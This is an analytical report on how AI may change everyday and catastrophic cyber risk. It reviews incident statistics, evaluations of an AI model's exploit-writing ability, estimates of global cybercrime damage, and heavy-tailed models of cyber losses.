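# Everyday cyber incidents and the risk of catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattacks

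## What is the difference between everyday cyber risk and catastrophic cyber risk?

Cyber risk is the possibility of harm through the misuse or failure of computer systems. Most recorded harm comes from familiar crimes, such as a gang encrypting a company's files and demanding a ransom, a thief copying a customer database, or an employee following a link in a forged email and giving away a password. These everyday incidents happen often enough for insurers, police and security firms to count them and work out what they usually cost. Catastrophic cyber risk concerns events with few or no precedents, such as an attack that cuts off a large region's electricity for weeks or one that disables the same software in thousands of organisations at once.

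People who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will favour cyber attackers or defenders tend to answer from data on how many ordinary intrusions occur, how often they succeed and what they cost. Many arguments for restricting advanced AI systems rest instead on the chance of a disaster. Because both are claims about cyber risk, people can easily mistake evidence about ordinary intrusions for evidence about disasters.

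### The measures and the scale of the losses

The *incident rate* is the number of cyber incidents of a stated kind per year, in total or per organisation. *Severity* is the damage done by one incident, in money, deaths or people affected. Most incidents are small relative to a national economy. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund put the typical reported direct loss at about $0.5 million. Large firms can lose far more. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. These sums exclude the cost of halted operations, lawyers and repairs. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

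The *tail* of the severity distribution consists of rare, very large events. One example is NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017. The usual estimate of its damage is roughly $10 billion, as much as 20,000 typical incidents. A hypothetical $100 billion event would equal 200,000 typical incidents.

A *cyber catastrophe* is a single event, or a set of events with one cause, that does far more damage than routine incidents. Which events count depends on the threshold. The Bybit theft qualifies if the threshold is $1 billion, although it hit one company and left everyone else's computers running. NotPetya is a borderline case at $10 billion. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by the AI developer Anthropic, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but notes that the figure is hard to estimate. Even a total that large doesn't imply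 that a catastrophe occurred, because many modest crimes could add up to it.

Two further measures account for rare events. The first, *exceedance probability*, is the chance that at least one event in a year does more damage than a stated amount. If the exceedance probability at $10 billion stays at 1%, a year with an event that exceeds $10 billion will occur once a century on average, though two such years could occur in a row. Exceedance probability at $10 billion doesn't measure how far above that amount the damage could go.

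*Expected annual harm* is the average damage per year over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance each year of losing $100 billion contributes $1 billion, the same as a certain loss of $1 billion every year. A government can budget for the certain loss, but the unlikely one may exceed what anyone has set aside.

### What AI does for attackers and defenders

AI makes cyberattacks faster and less dependent on skill. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short advisory study by a group of US experts, starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to secure every system all the time. AI reduces the time and labour needed to scout a network, find a flaw and deceive the staff. Co-author Nadya Bliss explains in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require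 a sophisticated attacker. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside check against about fifteen benchmarks, finds a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a known flaw into a break-in. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a UK government test, the model became the first to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the takeover would take people 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, however, so the test does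 not show how the model would fare against a well-guarded one.

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first and repair them. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It then invited about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Checking, disclosing and patching the flaws now takes longer than finding them. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first for a similar reason: to monitor networks, validate alerts and install patches, defenders must coordinate between teams and avoid breaking working systems. Over a longer period AI may favour defenders, who can see inside their own networks and could test and repair them continuously. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) doubts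 that this applies to most companies, which depend on old software and have few security staff. Restricting access to the models gives defenders some time, but the restrictions have already loosened. Anthropic has put a model of the same class on general release with safeguards, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes, and since October 2026 security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

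Whether all this gives attackers an advantage depends on how we measure it. The *offense-defense balance* is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that it can mean the incentive to attack, the amount each side has to spend, the extent of the damage, or the influence a small country gains by threatening a large one. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and expects AI to help attackers in some respects and defenders in others.

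Expert opinion is hard to interpret for the same reason. Cybersecurity Dive reports a survey in which 57% of experts thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, while more than eight in ten thought it very likely to improve every defensive capability listed. These findings are compatible, but two respondents who agree on every fact could give opposite answers about the balance if one is thinking of the number of break-ins and the other of the chance of a national blackout.

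### Why everyday and catastrophic risk can move apart

The argument that the two can diverge runs as follows:

1. Over a few years, incident counts, success rates and average losses describe common events, because common events supply nearly all the data.
2. A catastrophe is not a larger version of a common event. It depends at least partly on different causes.
3. A new technology can affect the causes of common events and the causes of catastrophes to different degrees, or in opposite directions.
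4. Everyday risk can therefore fall while the chance of a catastrophe rises, and it can rise while that chance falls.

The claim about averages is reasonable for short periods. An average over several centuries would include the catastrophes, but companies and governments work with five or ten years of records, which may well contain none.

Everyday and catastrophic cyber risk differ mainly in their causes. A ransomware gang wants money, so it has a reason to leave its victim able to pay, and a thousand such attacks cause a thousand separate losses. To do $100 billion of damage from one cause, an attacker would probably need to exploit a flaw that many organisations share or damage physical equipment that takes months to replace. The attacker would also have to want the destruction or be indifferent to it. Few threat actors (states, groups or individuals that carry out attacks or might do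 so) meet both conditions. In Lohn's account, criminals mostly seek financial gain, while terrorists seek disruption but have historically had little technical ability. States have the ability, but their aims vary, as does the effect of diplomatic pressure on them.

If an AI tool lets criminals attempt twice as many extortions, the incident rate goes up, but the chance of a $100 billion event may hardly change. A tool that gives a small destructive group the skill it lacked makes a catastrophe more likely. That may not change the incident rate, because one more group preparing one attack is invisible among thousands of crimes.

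Everyday and catastrophic cyber incidents have some of the same causes. Extortionists and saboteurs can both get in through stolen passwords and unpatched software, so a fix that keeps out one may keep out the other. If catastrophes were simply the upper end of one fixed distribution of severity, a fifth fewer incidents would mean roughly a fifth less chance of a catastrophe, and routine statistics would be a fair guide to both risks. But the mix of incidents can change along with their number, and routine statistics can then be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Evidence would be needed to show that AI is changing the mix.

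So far, reports of AI-run attacks mainly concern everyday risk. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on recent attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. The agents used common tools to exploit familiar weaknesses, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier ones. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google and its security firm Mandiant found a similar pattern in a system that, without human input, exploited flaws for which patches already existed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of hostile operations but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If that is right, AI should make everyday incidents more frequent before it makes catastrophic ones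 more likely.

Even that response was not yet clear in early November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, which most servers run on, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Later that month, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that four of the first five attacks with AI agents that Switzerland confirmed had succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Even at an infrastructure operator, a break-in leads to catastrophe only if the attacker can stop the service on a large scale and wants to.

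### An invented example

Everyday and catastrophic cyber risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose that every routine incident costs $1 million, and that the only possible catastrophe costs $100 billion and happens at most once a year. In Year A, there are 10,000 routine incidents and a 1% chance of the catastrophe. By Year B, better defences have cut routine incidents to 8,000, but the chance of the catastrophe has risen to 4%.

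| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine incidents | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Routine losses | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Chance of a $100 billion event | 1% | 4% |
| Contribution of that event to expected annual harm | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected annual harm | $11 billion | $12 billion |

Expected annual harm rises by $1 billion, or about 9%, to $12 billion. No single year produces that loss, because the actual loss in Year B is $8 billion in the 96% of cases without a catastrophe and $108 billion in the other 4%. In a Year B without a catastrophe, an observer who compares the records with those of an uneventful Year A finds a fifth fewer incidents, a fifth less money lost, the same cost per incident, and no sign that expected harm has risen. The records are accurate, and the defences really are better at stopping everyday incidents.

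Year B has higher expected harm than Year A only if its chance of catastrophe is above 3%, because the fall in routine losses saves $2 billion and each additional percentage point of catastrophe risk adds $1 billion. Conversely, a year with 10,500 routine incidents and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would look worse than Year A in the statistics, but its expected annual harm would be lower, at $10.7 billion.

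Even expected annual harm can fall while the chance of a catastrophe rises. If the chance of the catastrophe in Year B were 2%, expected annual harm would fall from $11 billion to $10 billion, although the exceedance probability at $50 billion would have doubled. Someone concerned with the average cost of cyber incidents could reasonably welcome that change, but someone who has to keep a country's hospitals running through the worst year could reasonably reject it.

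## What do routine statistics say about attackers and defenders?

Nobody counts every cyber incident. Security firms count the break-ins that clients pay them to investigate, police forces count complaints, and analysts who follow extortion gangs count the victims the gangs name publicly. These records conflict on whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Over the past fifteen years or so, defenders have become much quicker at finding intruders, but reported incidents and typical losses have both risen.

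### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A project at Columbia University has made probably the most systematic attempt to combine such records. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) sort the evidence into threat (how hard attackers have to work), vulnerability (how many weaknesses they can use) and consequence (how much harm results). For each, they list the trends they would expect if defenders were gaining ground, then check whether published data show them. For example, if defences are improving, attackers who used to log in with stolen passwords should have to use harder methods.

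Single statistics about attackers and defenders are ambiguous. Google observed 97 zero-days (flaws that defenders learn of only when someone attacks through them) in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Attackers may have become more capable, or quick patching may have left them with fewer old flaws to exploit and forced them to use new ones. Because of this ambiguity, Healey, Jain and Dab check whether separate sources point in the same direction. In *Is Defense Winning?* (2024), a set of slides from an earlier stage of their project, they concede that rigour isn't possible yet and may never be.

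The main figures in the 2025 article are these:

| Heading | Indicator | Starting point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time to detect and eject an intruder | over 400 days (2011) | about a dozen days |
| Vulnerability | Applications without a common serious flaw | 32% (2020) | 52% |
| Vulnerability | Median time to fix a serious flaw | 112 days (2017) | 37 days |
| Consequence | Reported incidents per quarter | 2008 level | 6.5 times as many |
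| Consequence | Chance that a typical firm has an incident | 2008 level | 3.7 times as high |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident | 2008 level | 15.2 times as high |

The fall in detection time has the best support. The figure comes from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, but Verizon and SecureWorks also found large falls in their own data. The fall remains after accounting for ransomware attacks, in which the attackers reveal themselves to their victims. IBM found a much smaller fall. *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (Healey, 2024) calls detection time perhaps the best indicator available.

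The software figures need more caution because they come from self-selected samples. Veracode, which sells tools that scan programs for flaws, reports how many applications have none of the flaws on a standard list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. Its sample includes only software that somebody chose to scan, and developers who never scan probably have the worst code. The figure for the time to fix a flaw has the same problem, because it comes from Cobalt, a firm that companies hire to attempt break-ins.

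Several things could explain why harm has grown while defences have improved. Companies depend on computers far more than they did in 2008, so attackers have more targets, and more laws now require victims to disclose incidents. Healey and Jain add that pressure on attackers drives the weakest groups out of business, leaving fewer but more dangerous ones. Risk has also shifted towards small businesses, which have become twice as likely to suffer an incident since 2008, while companies with revenues over $1 billion have become a third less likely.

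### Catastrophes as a separate indicator

Healey and Jain treat catastrophes separately from the general incident count. Under consequence, they list separate indicators for incidents that spread from one victim to thousands (such as NotPetya), incidents with catastrophic costs, incidents that matter to national security, and deaths. Their framework therefore allows for everyday and catastrophic risk to diverge.

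Healey and Jain find only one measure of consequence that is clearly falling, which is insurance payouts for catastrophic cyber incidents. This is weak evidence of safety, because payouts depend on how many firms buy cyber insurance and what their policies exclude, and a few quiet years would lower them regardless of the underlying chance of a disaster. Healey and Jain give no trend for cascading incidents, and they know of no solid data on the total number of deaths from cyber incidents.

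Some indirect evidence suggests that cyberattacks are becoming more dangerous. No country or US state had declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015. The number of declarations has grown since, although most were responses to the Colonial Pipeline attack. In 2024, senior US national-security officials met daily for more than a week because of a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare. Both attacks were extortion, so they are evidence that ordinary crime is reaching more important targets, but not that anyone is trying to cause a catastrophe.

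Healey also doubts that better general defences would do much against hostile states, which are persistent and capable. He would track attacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran on a separate curve. Governments and a few companies hold most of the data needed for this.

### The 2026 figures

The newest reports show a break in some of the favourable trends. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers investigations in 2025, the median time to detect an intruder rose from 11 days to 14. A summary on the site Fixed Intel gives Mandiant's median as 146 days in 2015 and 10 in 2023, so the rise is small compared with the earlier fall. In a companion post, Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who hide for long periods in edge devices, the equipment at the border of a network that security teams seldom monitor. Many of these intruders appear to be spies, or North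 Koreans working in foreign companies' IT departments. Healey expected general defences to miss patient intruders of this kind.

Detection times can also fall because attackers have become faster. Moyo (2026), in *Ransomware gangs intensify attacks in SA*, reports that the average detection time among clients of Cyanre, a South African security firm, fell from 117 days in 2024 to 18 in 2025. Cyanre attributes the drop to faster attackers, who in several cases carried out the whole operation within a day of getting in. A ransom demand reveals the breach, so a gang that sends its demand sooner shortens the detection time even if the defenders have not improved.

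Verizon's annual study of breaches is similarly hard to interpret. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, making flaws the leading way in, ahead of stolen credentials, for the first time in the study's 19 years. By Healey and Jain's logic this should be a good sign, since exploiting a flaw is harder than using a stolen password. But *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a commentary on the same data by the security vendor Tenable, reports that organisations also got worse at fixing known flaws, so exploitation may have become easier for attackers.

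AI further weakens the argument that faster attacks are a sign of better defense. Healey and Jain count it as a success for defenders that attackers exploited new flaws within five days of disclosure in 2023, compared with 63 days in 2018, because the change suggested that patching had forced attackers to hurry. Once an AI model can write the exploit, attackers may be faster because the work is easier, rather than because of patching. Verizon's data are from 2025, before the latest models, so they can't settle which explanation is right. *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Highlights* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the attacks in Verizon's report as largely consistent with those of earlier years, with some new methods.

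The growth in extortion is clearer. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026* counts the victims that gangs name on leak sites, where they threaten to publish stolen data. There were 1,497 in 2020, 4,478 in 2024 and 4,685 in the first nine months of 2025. The number of gangs rose from 33 to 89 over the same period, whereas Healey and Jain would expect consolidation if defenders were winning. In *Ransomware : un été 2026 d’une violence inédite*, Marchive (2026) reports that July and August 2026 broke all previous records, although summer is usually quiet.

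Ransomware gangs have not always made more money when they had more victims. Healey and Jain cite the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that total ransomware revenue fell by 35% in 2024 while the number of victims stayed at or near a record. TeckNexus' *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) notes that payments are still declining. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in France 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, the median demand dropped by 22% to $500,000. Of the victims whose data was encrypted, 76% used backups to recover it, up from 60% a year earlier.

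Falling payments also make the count of victims harder to interpret. Gangs mostly use leak sites to press victims who haven't paid, so if more companies refuse to pay, more names appear even if the number of attacks stays the same. This could account for some of the increase since 2020, though it would hardly explain the growing number of gangs.

### Reporting, definitions and vendors

Most victims never tell the authorities. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, collects estimates of the share who do. The head of the FBI's complaint centre put it at 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016, Britain's National Crime Agency puts it at about 14%, and for businesses it seems to lie between 10% and 18%. When so few victims report, a small change in reporting has a large effect on the statistics. If the share rose from 10% to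 12%, recorded crime would go up by a fifth even if the number of offences stayed the same.

DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) notes that the consultancy S-RM's Australian ransomware cases rose 27% in a year, and that Australia introduced the world's first law requiring companies to report ransom payments. The law may have brought more cases to light, or attackers may have targeted Australia more. One firm's caseload can't show which explanation is right.

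Other victims can't report attacks because they don't know about them. Lukosiute and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign whose operators kept access to some US infrastructure networks for up to five years before anyone found them. Counts of extortion victims are also incomplete, even though the gangs publicize their attacks. In Digitalisation World's *Cyber extortion victims grow by a record 77%* (2024), Orange Cyberdefense estimates that the true number is 50% to 60% higher than the number it observes.

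Definitions cause even larger discrepancies. *MIP attackers rank fourth on ransomware leak sites, says Microsoft* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that Microsoft counted 17 ransomware cases in South Africa, up from seven. Seven weeks later, Patel (2026) published a newspaper article titled *Hackers launch 33 million cyberattacks against SA as AI threat grows*. The two figures differ by a factor of almost two million. Totals in the tens of millions generally include every malicious file or connection that a security product blocks, whereas a ransomware case is an attack that got through, or nearly did. Even the increase in Microsoft's count can be correctly described as either "more than doubled" or "ten more cases".

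The choice of sample matters as much for losses. The IMF's typical loss of about $0.5 million comes from publicly reported incidents, and databases of these leave out nearly all the small ones. In a UK government survey of a random sample of businesses, those that had suffered a breach with a harmful outcome reported an average cost of £8,260 (about $10,600) for their worst one.

Many of the counts also come from companies that sell protection. Healey and colleagues complain that vendors design most metrics for people with the authority to buy security products, and seldom publish them as a series over time. IBM (2026) reports that AI and automation, both of which it sells, save defenders an average of $1.93 million per breach. The saving may be real, but organisations that can afford such tools probably also have better staff and backups, so a simple comparison of organisations with and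 without the tools would overstate it. Vendors can also benefit from making attackers look stronger, because a large and growing threat helps sales.

### How researchers arrive at $500 billion a year

Lukosiute and colleagues set out to replace vendors' totals with a more transparent estimate of annual cybercrime damage. They reviewed 27 existing estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and then built their own from surveys, which can reach victims who never went to the police. Their definition covers both hacking and online fraud. They count the money criminals take and the costs of response and prevention, but try to leave out lost business, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation.

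The first part is business losses. In the UK survey 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack within a year, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome. Multiplying these shares by the average cost gives the loss per business:

43% × 16% × £8,260 ≈ £570, or about $726

That covers only the worst incident of the year, so the researchers triple it. They then multiply by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32, roughly the ratio of the world economy to Britain's. The result is $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

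The tripling is a judgement, as they acknowledge. They estimate that a business that noticed any attack noticed about 20 in a year. If the worst one caused all the damage, the global figure would be about $60 billion, and if all 20 were equally bad, it would be about $1.2 trillion. They consider the lower end more realistic because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a year's harm.

For individuals, the study uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of cybercrime. It adjusts this figure for inflation and for crimes outside the six, multiplies it by the number of US adults and scales it up to the world economy, which again gives roughly $200 billion. The calculation assumes that the six crimes make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, which looks doubtful because the study gives their share in 2024 as 14%. Using 14%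 would raise the estimate of individual losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion.

The third part is prevention. Market researchers put global spending on cybersecurity at around $200 billion a year. Some of that pays for cleaning up after incidents, which the business figure already includes, so Lukosiute and colleagues assume half goes to prevention and add $100 billion.

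The sum is $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anthropic gave the same figure when it announced Project Glasswing. As a rough check, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. If that was a tenth of US losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world lost about $630 billion. If it was nine tenths, the world lost about $70 billion. The evidence therefore supports a figure in the hundreds of billions fairly well, but it is too weak to support any particular figure within that range.

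### AI's share of the attacks

Attempts to measure AI's contribution to attacks directly have measured very different things. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. Of the ransomware victims in the poll, 84% thought the attackers had used AI. Victims can rarely observe how a criminal wrote an email or chose a target, and "used AI" could mean anything from translating a message to running the entire operation. Verizon instead counted techniques, and found that attackers used AI for an average of 15 of them. That doesn't give a share of breaches either, but ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) has a headline attributing 31% of breaches to AI. The 31% is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether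 or not AI was involved.

Attacks that AI runs from start to finish still seem to be uncommon. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented what it considers the first ransomware operation of this kind (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Voici JADEPUFFER, le ransomware qui n'a plus besoin d'humain*). An engineer at the security firm Arctic Wolf said in a September interview that such operations were feasible but not yet the dominant model (Tredger, 2026, *SA firms urged to prep for more autonomous AI-driven orchestrated attacks*). In November Bitdefender published its first case of an attack shared between a human and an AI agent (analysed in Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*). Partial use of AI is better established. Extortionists now use it both to conduct attacks and to work out what stolen data are worth, according to Marchive (2026, *Ransomware & IA : l'union tant attendue est avérée*). These reports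 don't provide enough evidence to estimate the percentage of attacks that use AI, whether fully or partly.

Another option is to watch for a jump in total damage. Lukosiute and colleagues, who wanted a baseline for developers' capability thresholds, conclude that this wouldn't work. A 20% increase would add $100 billion to their central estimate, but the interval around that estimate is $900 billion wide.

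Surveys with inaccurate totals can still show trends if their errors stay much the same each year, but the errors in cybercrime data change. The six crimes in the American survey fell from 30% of complaints to 14% in five years as criminals moved into other kinds of fraud. The British cost figures include fewer than 80 large businesses, so one giant employer in the sample could shift the average. Reporting rates and legal definitions also change.

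Even if the total clearly rose, it would not be clear why. Criminals and defenders are adopting AI at the same time, and the total reflects the net effect of both, along with policing, cryptocurrency prices and other influences on crime. Lukosiute and colleagues propose instead tracking narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions on criminal forums and changes in the workforce of scam operations, and having a standing panel of experts judge them together.

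### The trends that hold up

Healey and Jain's test of whether separately collected data agree still separates the stronger findings from the weaker ones. The fall in detection time passes this test, because several firms with different clients found that intruders who once stayed hidden for months now typically stay hidden for days or weeks. Faster extortion doesn't explain all of that change. The growth of extortion also passes, because Chainalysis tracks payments, Orange Cyberdefense tracks leak sites, and both found numbers of victims at or near a record. The amount of growth is less certain, because refusals to pay can inflate the leak-site count.

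The evidence that harm has shifted towards small businesses is thinner, and comes from one company's data series. Orange's finding that businesses with fewer than 250 employees suffer two thirds of extortion attacks doesn't quite confirm the shift, because nearly all businesses are that small. A large company is still much likelier to be a victim than a small one, even if the gap has narrowed. Large companies also include many of the banks, hospital groups and electricity suppliers whose failure would harm the most people. When Healey and Jain published their findings in July 2025, they had not yet analysed the consequences for such organisations separately.

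## How are losses from cyber incidents distributed?

Estimating the chance of a $10 billion or $100 billion event requires knowing how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, as well as how many incidents occur and how large a typical loss is. Human heights, for example, become rarer very quickly above the average. The tallest man on record was less than twice the average height, so adding him to a group of a hundred would barely change the group's average.

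Losses from cyber incidents appear to be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses are common enough to account for much or most of the total. In the IMF's 2024 chapter on cyber risk, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues found that half of the direct losses firms reported from cyber incidents, malicious or not, were below about $0.4 million, and three quarters were below $2.8 million. Yet the credit-reporting agency Equifax paid more than $1 billion in penalties after a 2017 breach, roughly 2,500 times the median loss, according to the IMF's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* (2024).

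### Power laws and the tail exponent

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law:

P(loss ≥ V) = (u/V)^b, for V ≥ u

Here u is the smallest loss to which the rule applies, and b is the *tail exponent*, which sets how fast the chance of an event falls as its size grows. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Since u is fixed, the probability is proportional to V^(−b), so making V ten times larger divides the probability by 10^b, whatever the starting size. An event ten times larger is a hundred times rarer if b = 2, but only about five times rarer if b = 0.7.

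The exponent also determines how the size of the largest incident grows with the number of incidents. The largest of n incidents will typically be near the size that one incident in n exceeds. Setting (u/V)^b equal to 1/n gives that size as V = u × n^(1/b). If b = 0.7 and u is $1 million, the largest of 100 incidents should be on the scale of $700 million, and the largest of 1,000 on the scale of $19 billion. This scale grows about 27 times when the number of incidents grows tenfold, because 10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27. The actual maximum can be far above or below it.

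### What it means for the mean to be infinite

If b is 1 or less, the power law has an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the St. Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible outcome pays twice as much as the one before but is half as likely, so each adds $1 to the average payout. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the average is infinite, although every actual payout is finite.

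Cyber losses can be sorted in the same way into tenfold bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. With b = 0.7, each band holds a fifth as many incidents as the one below it, but the losses are ten times larger, so the band contributes twice as much to the mean. With b = 1, every band contributes the same amount. The contributions shrink from each band to the next and add up to a finite mean only when b is above 1.

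Actual losses can't have an infinite mean, because nobody can lose more money than exists. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that capping losses can give varying or misleading results. To see why, suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law, except that any loss above a cap is counted as equal to the cap.

| Tail exponent | Mean loss with a $1 billion cap | Mean loss with a $1 trillion cap |
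|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $24 million | $208 million |
| 1.24 | $4.4 million | $5.0 million |

The cap hardly affects the mean with the lighter tail, but with the heavier tail the mean depends mostly on the cap, which no recorded incident has come near. In that case, average losses over a few years are a poor guide to the long-run average.

This is a problem for insurers, who depend on averaging. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares the effect of averaging n independent losses under different distributions. If the losses follow a bell curve, the spread of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For one standard distribution with b = 1, it doesn't shrink at all, and for one with b = 0.5 it grows in proportion to n. The paper also proves that pooling can fail even when losses are capped. Under any cap, averaging works once the pool is large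 enough, but that might take more companies than exist.

### Estimates from breaches, companies and police complaints

Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. They measured size by the number of people's records lost, which reached more than 90 million in the breach of the retailer TJX. For breaches above about 70,000 records, they estimated a power-law exponent of b = 0.7 ± 0.1 using maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. A more flexible curve that can bend downwards fitted no better than the power law above 70,000 records. It fitted better below that size, which they attribute to small breaches missing from the data.

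The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportions of large and small breaches stayed much the same. These proportions were also similar in business, education, government and medicine. The incident rate in those years was therefore a fair guide to how often very large data breaches occurred. This is evidence against assuming that everyday and extreme risk usually diverge, although it covers only stolen and leaked data, from before ransomware became a large business.

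With an exponent b of 0.7, cumulative losses grow faster than linearly over time, even if the incident rate is steady. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total grows roughly as t^(1/b), or t^1.4. Ten years would bring about 27 times the losses of one year, because a longer period gives more chances for an enormous breach.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) measured losses in money, using Advisen, a commercial database of cases compiled from news reports, regulators and other public sources. The database held more than 132,000 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 (under 3%) had both a known loss and the company details the researchers needed. Among 719 malicious data breaches, the median loss was $0.53 million and the mean was $24.9 million.

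They estimated the exponent with the Hill method, which uses only losses above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is $10 million and three losses exceed it, at $20 million, $40 million and $100 million. These are 2, 4 and 10 times the threshold. The natural logarithms of those ratios average 1.46, and the reciprocal of that average gives b ≈ 0.68. If the largest loss were $1 billion instead, the estimate would drop to 0.45.

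Malavasi and colleagues typically estimated a tail index below 0.5 across incident types and business sectors, and conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. The conclusion may be right, but the exact figure deserves little weight. Chen and Wang suggest applying the Hill method to roughly the largest 1% to 5% of observations, which would be only one to five of the 110 extortion cases in this sample. The sample also mixes very different kinds of incident. More than a third are cases where someone used personal information to contact people or publicise them without permission, which is often a breach of privacy law rather than a break-in. Only six cases involve industrial controls, the category that includes power plants and electrical grids.

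French police data suggest a lighter tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses complaints made between July 2015 and April 2019 to the Gendarmerie, which polices the areas outside France's big cities. Of 208,037 complaints, 60,985 stated a financial loss. Most came from individuals, and most of the larger ones concerned fraud. The median loss was €522 and the largest about €8 million. The researchers checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand, because a misplaced decimal point could create a false extreme.

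Dacorogna and colleagues fitted one curve to the ordinary losses and a power-law tail to those above about €10,000, the top 3.4%. Their algorithm chose the threshold and estimated the tail exponent b at 1.24, which means that a loss ten times larger is about 17 times rarer and that the mean loss is finite. They consider the risk insurable only if the mean is finite. But two standard methods applied to the same losses gave exponents of about 1.02 and 1.04, with margins of error that include values below 1, where the mean would be infinite. They prefer their own estimate because it follows the very largest losses more closely. That is reasonable, but the finite mean is less certain than the narrow error margin around 1.24 suggests.

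The French result doesn't necessarily contradict the American ones. A fraudster can take only what a person has or can borrow, and personal wealth varies less than the resources of companies. Maillart and Sornette found a similar effect in their data. Among organisations of similar size, breach sizes had an upper limit, and the limit rose somewhat faster than the number of employees. Part of the heavy tail therefore comes from a few very large organisations.

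### The IMF's $2.5 billion estimate

In April 2024 the IMF announced that the size of extreme losses had "more than quadrupled since 2017 to $2.5 billion". This is a modelled figure for the worst loss suffered by any one firm in a country in a year, not the average of the worst losses on record or the loss that a given firm should expect once a decade. Barbosa and colleagues estimate that this worst loss had a one-in-ten chance of reaching $2.49 billion in 2021, compared with the same chance of reaching $536 million in 2017. The median worst loss rose less, from $58 million to $141 million.

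The IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), a technical annex to the chapter, explains how the economists modeled the largest losses. They divided the largest loss in each country and year by the average operating income of firms there, then fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, a standard family of curves for the maximum of many observations. The model allows for differences between countries, such as the size of the economy and the quality of telecommunications.

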